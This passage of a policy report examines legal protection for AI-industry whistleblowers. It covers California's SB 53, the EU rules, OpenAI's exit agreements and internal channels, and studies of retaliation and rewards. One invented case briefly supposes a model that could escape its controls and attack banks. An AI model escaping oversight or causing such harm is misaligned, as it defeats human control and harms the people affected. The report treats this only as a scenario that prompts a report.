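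| Who can receive it? | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Can they tell the press? | No | No | In limited circumstances | No |
| In force? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the AI Act since August 2026 | No |

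### Three invented cases

A safety researcher in San Francisco tests a new model and concludes that it could escape its controls and attack several banks, causing losses above $1 billion. She sends her results to California's attorney general, and the company demotes her. SB 53 protects her because assessing such risks is her job, the attorney general is a permitted recipient, and a demotion is retaliation. The company's best argument would be that her estimate of the damage was unreasonable.

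If she had expected $300 million of damage, SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not apply. She might still have a claim under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that the company had lied to the public about its monitoring. Under the federal bill, she could base her claim on the danger itself. If she worked in Dublin and reported to the AI Office, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act, for example by failing to reduce a systemic risk.

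In the second case, a self-employed contractor attacks models to find their weaknesses. He tells a manager at the developer that the company has missed the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, and the company ends his contract. He has reported a clear violation to a suitable person, but California protects only employees. He could argue that he was in practice an employee, and LawAI thinks this might work for someone with a long-term, full-time contract with one company.

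The European rules would protect a contractor like him who reported a breach of the AI Act, and they count ending a contract early as retaliation. The federal bill also covers contractors, but missing a California deadline doesn't violate federal law. For the bill to protect him, he would have to say that the company had failed to deal properly with a danger. The experts' recommendation to Newsom would solve his problem more directly.

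In the third case, an engineer tells a journalist that her company is about to release a model that is legal but, in her view, very dangerous. The company fires her the next day and admits that the article was the reason. Even with that proof, she almost certainly has no legal claim, because neither California's laws nor the federal bill would protect a disclosure to the press.

In Europe, a worker may go public in some situations, such as when an authority has failed to act within three months or the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. But the Directive would still require the disclosure to concern a breach of the rules, and the engineer believes the release is lawful.

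There are good reasons to treat disclosures to the press differently from reports to officials. An official can keep a method for making a weapon secret, but nobody can take it back once a newspaper has printed it. A mistaken report to an official also does less harm to an innocent company. But these reasons hold only if the official can act on the report. If the attorney general has no power to stop a lawful release, the engineer may reasonably think that only publicity could stop it, and she would have to risk her job to go to the press.

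### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appears in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. Sayidali and colleagues write that she also raised concerns about child safety, and that the company fired her within weeks of her objections.

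OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Landymore reports that the company said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister says the discrimination allegation is "absolutely false", and Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) also reports her denial.

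An outsider can't tell from the order of events alone why the company acted. It might have used a complaint against a critic as an excuse to get rid of her, but it would also have had to deal with a serious complaint about an executive even if she had recently criticised a product.

A court would also want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, who decided to fire the executive, whether those people knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. If the complaint came before her objections and an independent investigator upheld it, OpenAI would have a strong defence. If it came afterwards and others had received only a warning for the same behaviour, she would have a strong case. The company holds nearly all of this information, and some of it concerns the colleague's private affairs.

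Both motives could also have played a part. Managers might sincerely believe a complaint and still be less forgiving towards someone who had caused them trouble. Under the two-step test, her objections would then be a contributing factor, and OpenAI would have to show it was highly probable that it would have fired her anyway.

But she might not qualify for protection under either law. Erotica in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Section 1102.5 would help only if she had told her managers about something she reasonably believed to be illegal. If she had only argued that the product was a bad idea, neither law would protect her, even if OpenAI fired her for saying so.

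### Trade secrets and poor performers

Companies have a legitimate worry that wider protection would expose their trade secrets. OnLabor, a labour law blog, describes a trade-off between protecting useful disclosures and protecting those secrets, but its commentary favours the federal bill because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure. The worry is greater with contractors, who may also work for a rival. California's expert report of June 2025 noted that extending protection to contractors and other third parties involves trade-offs, according to Open Legal Blog Archive.

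Limiting reports to recipients such as an attorney general, who doesn't compete with AI developers, removes much of the risk that a rival will learn confidential information. The California Legislature also exempted covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a rival can't get one by asking the state. An employee can usually report that a monitoring system doesn't work without describing the model's design.

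Trade-secret law is riskier for people who report lawful dangers than for those who report violations. A 2016 federal law lets someone confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention dangers that break no law. Section 1102.5 has an exception that lets employers act against employees who reveal trade secrets, while SB 53's ban on retaliation has no such exception. An engineer who included secret test results in a warning about a lawful danger might therefore be safe from dismissal under SB 53 but still have to defend a trade-secrets lawsuit.

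Employers also fear that bad workers will use these laws to keep their jobs. A worker who expects to be fired could file a report the day before. SB 53 gives some protection against this, because the worker needs reasonable cause to believe the report, and a temporary injunction doesn't stop a developer from disciplining or firing someone for unrelated conduct. A manager with six months of dated complaints about missed deadlines should be able to show that the worker would have been fired anyway.

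The objection still has some force because "clear and convincing" is a demanding standard. In the earlier example, the company lost even though the judge thought it would probably have fired the engineer anyway. Some employers will keep a poor worker, or pay one to leave, to avoid that risk. A lower standard would spare them, but it would also let more companies get away with punishing a critic by pointing to a plausible fault in the critic's work, and nearly everyone who has worked somewhere for several years has one on their record.

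## Confidentiality agreements, equity and internal reporting channels

An AI developer can keep critics quiet without dismissing them by having workers sign confidentiality agreements when they join or leave, and by making their equity depend on compliance. It can also give workers a safe way to raise concerns with someone in the company who can act on them.

### Secrets and criticism

A confidentiality clause forbids a worker from revealing information the company hasn't made public, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with facts that are already public.

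When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), his message was not new to people in the industry, and one colleague said he had taken the group chat public. A confidentiality clause would do little to prevent a statement like that, because it is an opinion and reveals no technical secret, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid it.

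Confidentiality clauses often cover much more than a company needs to keep from its rivals. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, such as the design of a new model, which would help another organisation copy a system, from the much larger class of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. For example, a manager's message that the team will fix the monitoring after launch is confidential but not a trade secret, and the company may want to hide it mainly to avoid embarrassment.

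### How equity enforces a promise of silence

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity "vests", or becomes the worker's own, in stages over several years. Someone who resigns in protest normally loses whatever hasn't vested. The company can also put conditions on vested equity, because it writes the governing documents, though vested equity should be as secure as salary already paid.

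A company can use those conditions to enforce either clause more easily than by suing. A lawsuit is public, and the company has to prove that a former employee broke the promise of silence and usually show what harm it did. If the equity documents allow the company to cancel the former employee's shares, it can do so and leave them to sue. Workers at a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange and often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, so it can also penalize a critic less visibly by excluding them from the sale.

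### The OpenAI exit agreements

In spring 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people).

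OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In a separation letter, OpenAI told people with vested equity that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it, so the company was offering them only what they had already earned in exchange for their silence.

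Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* gives it as 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was about $350,000. Refusing preserved his freedom to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement and had no right to reveal the company's secrets.

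The public hadn't heard of the agreement partly because everyone who signed it had promised not to mention it. The news therefore had to come from someone who had refused to sign or was willing to break the promise.

After Vox published its report in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reported that Altman also said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents that complicate this account. Jason Kwon, another senior executive, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held the equity. The signatures show that the terms had reached the company's leaders, but they don't prove that Altman knew about the clause, because executives sometimes sign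 papers they haven't read closely.

The fact that OpenAI never used the clause is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the company would have no occasion to use it if the threat alone kept workers quiet. A worker with $2 million at stake who sees a 10% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking, and most people would keep quiet to avoid that.

OpenAI soon reversed course and wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. The release applied to one-directional agreements, which bound only the employee. *OpenAI Fallout* points out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message, and that anyone still under such an agreement couldn't say so.

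In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, confidentiality and severance agreements. They mainly alleged that workers could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which draws on a Washington Post report. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

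### What the "Right to Warn" letter achieved

Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 people behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), the open letter of June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, which says something about how safe they felt a few weeks after the reversal. The letter asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

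1. They will make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
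4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

The demand about non-disparagement has had the most success. OpenAI reversed its position, and in July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, which it would not enforce against people who raised safety concerns. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It doesn't forbid a developer from paying a departing employee to promise not to criticise it publicly.

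Anonymous reporting has partly become law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But neither gives workers a way to report to an independent expert organisation, and an internal channel is not verifiably anonymous if workers have to take the company's word that nobody can trace them.

Public criticism still depends mostly on the company's goodwill. In a statement on its current policy, OpenAI (2026) calls rigorous debate essential but says its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. In the policy itself, OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct and asks staff to report them through the same channels as fraud.

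No American law or published policy of a leading developer adopts the last principle, the right to publish confidential information when everything else has failed. The EU's Whistleblower Directive comes closest, by protecting some public disclosures of breaches. OpenAI explains this protection in an appendix for its EU staff but offers nothing similar to its American staff.

### Where the law overrides a secrecy agreement

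In the United States, SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023, the privately held energy company Monolith Resources agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made workers give up whistleblower rewards, even though the agreements let them report to the government. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI objected to the same kind of term.

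The rule is only about securities law. It would help an engineer with evidence that executives lied to investors about safety. It would not help an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but has seen nobody mislead an investor, or one who goes to a journalist or a state official instead of the SEC. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning to sell shares to the public, so their statements about safety may soon matter to many more investors.

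The other rule is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives people immunity when they confidentially report a suspected violation to an official or a lawyer, even if the report reveals a trade secret. They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the worker under the Act.

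This immunity is broader than the SEC's rule because it covers suspected violations of any law and reports to state and local officials. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or excuse someone who broke into a restricted system to get the evidence. It also applies only to trade-secret claims, so a company might still claim that the worker broke a contract by revealing confidential information that wasn't a trade secret.

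Suppose an engineer has a memo showing that executives knew their monitoring system was faulty while they told investors that it worked. Both rules will help her if she sends the memo to the SEC, but neither will if she sends it to a newspaper. If the executives made no false statements and the release is legal, neither rule will help her, wherever she sends the memo. SB 53 could still override her contract if she is a covered employee and reports a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general.

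OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that cited the risk to trade secrets when they lobbied against laws protecting whistleblowers, The Information reports.

### What an internal channel needs

SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel took effect on 1 January 2026. Eleven days later, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which had grown from three pages to 13. AIWI judged it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old version and found that the new one at least partly met eight. OpenAI said it had already been working on the revision.

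A frightened employee will look for anonymity first. OpenAI's board received the results of an investigation into Altman's conduct in March 2024. According to Transformer, employees had reportedly had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. In April 2024, OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line. The company says it can't see the technical data that would identify a caller, but can send the person questions through the system. The details of a report can still reveal who made it, however. If only four people attended the meeting where a manager dropped a test, a complaint about that meeting narrows the search to those four.

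The person who receives a report shouldn't answer to the people it accuses. OpenAI's old policy heavily involved the legal team, which AIWI criticised as a conflict of interest. The National Whistleblower Center says a company's lawyers must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". The new policy gives the central role to the Compliance team, but AIWI can't tell how independent that team is from the lawyers and executives. SB 53 doesn't specify who should receive reports.

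Deadlines and feedback matter because unanswered reports discourage further reporting. SB 53 requires the company to give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30, unless there are special circumstances. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of cases.

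These promises appear in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, so they do less for people who raise concerns about AI safety. Those concerns have a separate procedure with no deadline, in which Compliance tells the person when its review has ended. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

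That may work well when managers haven't heard about a problem. But if the engineer reports a faulty monitoring system, and the managers already know about it and want to release the model anyway, Compliance could conclude that the right people had decided and close the case. She would do better to show that the managers were deliberately breaking OpenAI's safety policy, since the company treats that as misconduct and would investigate it.

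A channel also needs a record that people outside the case can review. A board that sees five complaints about the same manager, for example, can notice a pattern that reviewers handling them separately missed. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern, but its policy doesn't provide for regular reports to the board. SB 53 requires the developer to share anonymous reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report.

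An engineer with a safety concern may need to take it to the board herself. OpenAI's policy allows its Compliance team to pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't give staff a direct route to the committee or an appeal if Compliance decides not to pass the concern on. Transluce, an outside assessor, negotiated the right to take its concerns straight to the committee.

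OpenAI's written ban on retaliation covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and it includes subtle mistreatment such as isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This exception is reasonable, but a manager could use it to disguise retaliation. Such a promise is usually a policy rather than a contract, and AIWI warns that it creates no enforceable right unless the company clearly states that it does. American employment contracts often state the opposite. An employee who suffers for using the channel will probably have to rely on the retaliation laws, which have gaps.

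### What the developers have published

As of January 2026, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks. In the table, "unpublished" means the company has not released a policy that would let outsiders check the answer.

| | Anonymous channel | Who receives a report? | Who can use it? | What remains unpublished? |
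|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's minimum | Required at the largest developers | The developer decides | Covered employees | The law requires notice to covered staff, not publication |
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance team | Employees, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | Number and results of reports |
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Employees, directors and apparently some outside partners | Policies on other misconduct; results of reports |
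| Google DeepMind | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | The policy and its results |
| Meta | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | The policy and its results |
| xAI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | The policy and its results |
| Mistral | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | The policy and its results |

Anthropic's policy is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover every violation of law. Anthropic says other policies, which it hadn't made public, deal with the rest. AIWI notes that outside research partners and evaluators do seem to be able to use the channel, which could help an auditor who sees the company breaking its own rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements.

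SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or through an annual written notice that each employee acknowledges, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Some of the unpublished policies may therefore be good and well known to staff. Google DeepMind and xAI have answered questions about their policies for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), but outsiders cannot compare the answers with the documents.

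xAI's explanation for keeping its policy private, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), was that it applies only to xAI employees. That isn't much of a reason. Someone deciding whether to take a job there might like to read it, and a procedure for handling complaints is hardly a trade secret. Companies in other industries publish more. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. None of the AI developers in the table did.

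Even a good policy fails if employees don't trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channel. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowers' organisation may be more suspicious than their colleagues, so these interviews can't show how common such fears are. A developer could find out with an anonymous staff survey and publish the result.

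### Help from outside the company

An employee who distrusts the internal channel can get advice before deciding what to do. AIWI, based at a German whistleblowers' organisation, runs a Contact Hub that connects insiders with specialised nonprofits and pro bono lawyers. It also offers Defense Grants to people who may lose their income or have to fight a case. Without this money, an employee with a strong claim may have to settle early because the company can afford to wait.

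AIWI's Third Opinion service is for people who aren't sure whether they have found anything serious. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information, helps choose independent experts, and gets their answers anonymously over a secure platform. For example, an engineer could ask whether a certain kind of gap in monitoring would normally delay a release, without naming her employer or the model. The answers might reassure her. If they don't, she can better show that her belief is reasonable, which most whistleblower laws require. However, the experts may miss the most important detail because they can't see the evidence.

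The trade-secrets immunity lets her show a lawyer evidence of a violation, such as the memo about the monitoring system.

Employees can also protect one another by organising, since it is harder to single out one critic in a large group. After the Hugging Face attack, staff at several developers began to organise, and some formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, The Irish Times reports. Much of this organising took place in encrypted chats and at private dinners, however, and OpenAI's policy lists the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as a possible security violation. The rule is probably aimed at leaks of company data, but employees who are unsure whether it covers these chats may avoid them.

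### Should employees report internally first?

Companies want employees to raise concerns internally first, for good reasons. A manager can stop a release the same afternoon, while an official may need weeks to understand the problem. Internal reporting also keeps the company's secrets inside, and a colleague may have an innocent explanation that makes an investigation unnecessary. Most people seem to prefer this order too. AIWI cites a 2021 SEC report in which about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower rewards had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation.

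An internal report can warn the people responsible and let them learn or guess who made it. They can then prepare a defence, restrict the employee's access to files or start recording her mistakes. At OpenAI, she can't safely copy everything before reporting, because company policy treats taking documents out of its systems as theft unless the law protects it.

Critics of internal reporting often cite research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and others, which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure does not by itself show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 90% of whistleblowers report internally, they would make up about 90% of the cases even if the two routes were equally risky. To compare the risks, we would also need to know how many people used each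 route without facing retaliation.

An employee who reports a concern only inside the company may not be legally protected from retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, which is about securities violations, doesn't protect someone who hasn't reported to the SEC. SB 53 does protect a covered employee who tells a manager with authority over her. Whether it is safer to report internally or externally first therefore depends on which law the employee would rely on, and she should ask a lawyer before making her first report.

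Where the engineer should report first also depends on whether senior staff already know that the monitoring system is faulty. If they don't, she should probably tell them at once. If they know and plan to release the model in a week anyway, they would learn nothing from her report except her name. Even a company that met a 30-day deadline for its first update could send it about three weeks after the launch. She then has good reason to go to the attorney general straight away, or at the same time as she reports internally. OpenAI's policy allows this, and staff don't have to tell the company beforehand.

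The Right to Warn letter accepts that employees should first raise concerns through an anonymous internal process once an adequate one exists, provided it also reaches regulators and an independent organisation. Until then, it says employees should remain free to go to the public.

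## What protection and rewards have achieved for whistleblowers

Most of the evidence on how whistleblowers have fared, and whether their reports did any good, is about fraud at American companies. This is because fraud cases often end in lawsuits, which leave records that researchers can count.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholders' lawsuits, removed those dismissed by judges or settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who had first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%.

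The true figure for employees may be higher, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the researchers would have credited the journalist. They also couldn't count frauds that nobody exposed. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of the 216 cases may have been mistakes rather than frauds.

Only 17 employees had their names made public, and 82% of them said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than those who kept quiet, and they didn't attract significantly more new clients.

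A much larger study suggests that retaliation is about as common as Dyck and colleagues found, but that most whistleblowers eventually recover. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) traced up to 1,168 people who had sued companies under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. Among 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37% said the company had fired them, 16% reported harassment, and only 20% reported no retaliation.

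The researchers compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7% to 9% lower, a loss of roughly $6,000 a year. They were not noticeably more likely to divorce or go bankrupt.

These income figures are rough, because the researchers didn't know what anyone earned and used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing, so the real losses could be considerably larger.

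Dey and colleagues also found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, they went about 1.1 years between jobs. Of the 89, 52% found a job as good as the old one or better, 10% found a worse one, and 21% became self-employed. People whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep a profile up to date, so these results may also be too optimistic.

### How often protected employees win

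The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of publicly traded companies what many experts considered the best whistleblower protection in the world. It has the same employee-friendly two-step test as California's SB 53. Employees first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, and can appeal to one of the department's judges.

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined all of the more than 700 decisions the Department of Labor made in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it resolved, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges found for the employee in 6 of 93 appeals.

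Most of the employees lost before anyone considered why the company had punished them. About two-thirds of the losing claims at OSHA, and 95% of those before the judges, failed on legal grounds. Some employees had worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a publicly traded company, and the judges decided that the Act didn't cover them. Others had reported fraud that wasn't against shareholders. A third of those who lost before the judges had missed the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint, which Congress extended to 180 days in 2010.

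When OSHA examined the company's reasons, it found for the employee only 11% of the time, compared with 56% for the judges. The comparison is rough because the judges reached that step in very few cases. But Moberly concluded that OSHA had often misapplied the test to employees' disadvantage, and he suggested that this was partly because it was short of money for investigations.

Later results were no better. By June 2010 the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). The table below totals the outcomes OSHA published for complaints under the Act in fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

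| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Employee took the case to a federal court | 89 | 11% |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 10% |
| Total | 803 | 100% |

Employees won 2% of the complaints that OSHA either upheld or dismissed, about the same rate as before 2010. That rate understates what employees gained, since nearly a fifth of all complaints ended in a settlement. The figures don't show how much those employees received. A company might pay a few thousand dollars to end a weak complaint, or several years' salary to settle one it could lose.

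Many of the complaints may be weak, and companies with hopeless cases have good reason to settle before OSHA rules against them, so a low success rate doesn't prove that OSHA treats employees unfairly. But Moberly's findings about deadlines and definitions suggest that people with good cases can lose, and SB 53 has narrow definitions of its own. An employee who sues under SB 53 at least goes to court and doesn't depend on OSHA to apply the two-step test correctly.

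The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have AI workers take their complaints to the Department of Labor first. OSHA's whistleblower programme, which handles complaints under 25 laws, shrank from 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. New cases per employee rose from 22 to 29 over the same period. The department has proposed moving 38 of the staff to a new office that would handle complaints under all the laws except the main one on workplace safety. If Congress passes the AI bill without paying for more investigators, AI workers' complaints will add to caseloads that are already rising.

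### Does protection bring more reports?

A protection law could succeed even if few people win cases under it, because it might deter retaliation and encourage employees to speak up. Dyck and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing frauds that came to light before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. The share that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The researchers found no evidence that the Act's protection affected employees, but they had few employee cases to compare.

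The size of the penalty for retaliation seems to matter. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing made workplaces safer only where the penalties for breaking them were strong enough. SB 53's penalty of at most $10,000 per violation would do little to deter a frontier developer, so most of the deterrence in California will have to come from the damages and legal fees that employees can win in court.

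Reducing the financial loss from being fired may also encourage employees to report problems. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce this loss without changing anyone's legal rights. After the increases, employees made more safety complaints to the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints can't all have been groundless. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

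Unemployment benefits would make little difference to a researcher earning $400,000 a year. An equivalent for AI workers would have to be much larger, such as a fund that paid most of a dismissed worker's salary until the case ended. AIWI's Defense Grants are a small step toward this.

### What is known about internal channels

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of internal reporting systems. It covers nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, using data from NAVEX, which sells such systems. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a 2018 version of the research found that companies faced fewer lawsuits when more employees made reports, the reports contained more information, and managers followed up more often. Welch's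 summary on NAVEX's website adds that companies with more reports paid less to settle lawsuits and had fewer employees go to regulators.

So a developer that receives no reports shouldn't conclude that it has no problems, since its staff may simply distrust the channel.

But the study doesn't show that installing a hotline prevents lawsuits. A company whose managers listen to staff will probably get more reports and also make fewer mistakes, and it might have done just as well without the hotline. It is also unclear whether a drop in reports to regulators benefits the public, because some companies will have solved the problem while others will have persuaded the employee to drop it.

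In the whistleblower lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, 60% of employees who had complained internally said their company ignored them, and 10% said it tried to cover the problem up. Only 6% said it opened an investigation. These employees had a reason to portray the company badly, and those whose complaints led to a solution would have had no need to sue.

Most of the whistleblowers had gone to their supervisor or to top management, and hardly any had used a hotline. Dey and colleagues cite research by Eugene Soltes, who tested the hotlines of 250 companies and found obstacles to reporting at 20% of them, including wrong phone numbers and broken websites. A similar test of the anonymous channels that SB 53 requires would be cheap. An auditor with permission to send in a few harmless reports could learn whether anyone answered, how long it took and whether the reports reached the directors.

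### How rewards work

The United States also pays some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The whistleblower files the lawsuit secretly, and the Department of Justice investigates, usually for about two years, before deciding whether to join the case. It joins about a quarter of these cases. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone.

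Under a programme that Congress created in 2010, whistleblowers can report violations of securities law to the SEC without filing a lawsuit. If their information is original and the penalties exceed $1 million, they may qualify for an award, which is a share of the money that the SEC actually collects.

Suppose a company overcharges the government by $30 million. A court triples this to $90 million and adds $10 million in penalties, so the company pays $100 million. The table shows what the whistleblower could receive, and what the SEC could award if it collected the same amount for securities fraud.

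| Programme | Whistleblower's share | Award on $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act, government joins the case | 15–25% | $15–25 million |
| False Claims Act, whistleblower continues alone | 25–30% | $25–30 million |
| SEC | 10–30% | $10–30 million |

If the company in the securities case went bankrupt after paying only $40 million, the SEC's award would fall to between $4 million and $12 million.

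Such awards are rare. Dey and colleagues calculate an expected award of about $140,000 by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. That would cover the estimated income loss of $6,500 a year for about 21 years. But in this calculation more than four out of five whistleblowers get nothing, even if they lose their jobs, and the others get $760,000 each. Those who get an award wait an average of four years for it.

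### Do rewards expose more wrongdoing?

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in healthcare can often claim a reward because the government pays many of the bills.

Healthcare workers might speak up more for other reasons, such as concern for patients. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management it had. But hospitals and oil companies, for example, may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

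Dey and colleagues have better evidence, because they could compare similar lawsuits before and after rewards became more generous. They used 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, a period when decisions by three federal appeals courts raised what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to earn. In 1994, one stopped the government from vetoing a settlement in a case it hadn't joined. In 2002, a second let whistleblowers claim more than the amount in their original complaint, and in 2007 a third allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses. Lawsuits in courts elsewhere in the country served as the comparison.

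After these decisions, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected regions. The number in other regions didn't fall, so whistleblowers weren't simply moving their cases to the more generous courts. The government investigated the average case 36.5% longer. The share of cases it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%.

The study shows that somewhat larger rewards bring in somewhat more cases. It doesn't show what would happen if a country with no rewards introduced them, and it covers only fraud against the government.

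### Objections to paying whistleblowers

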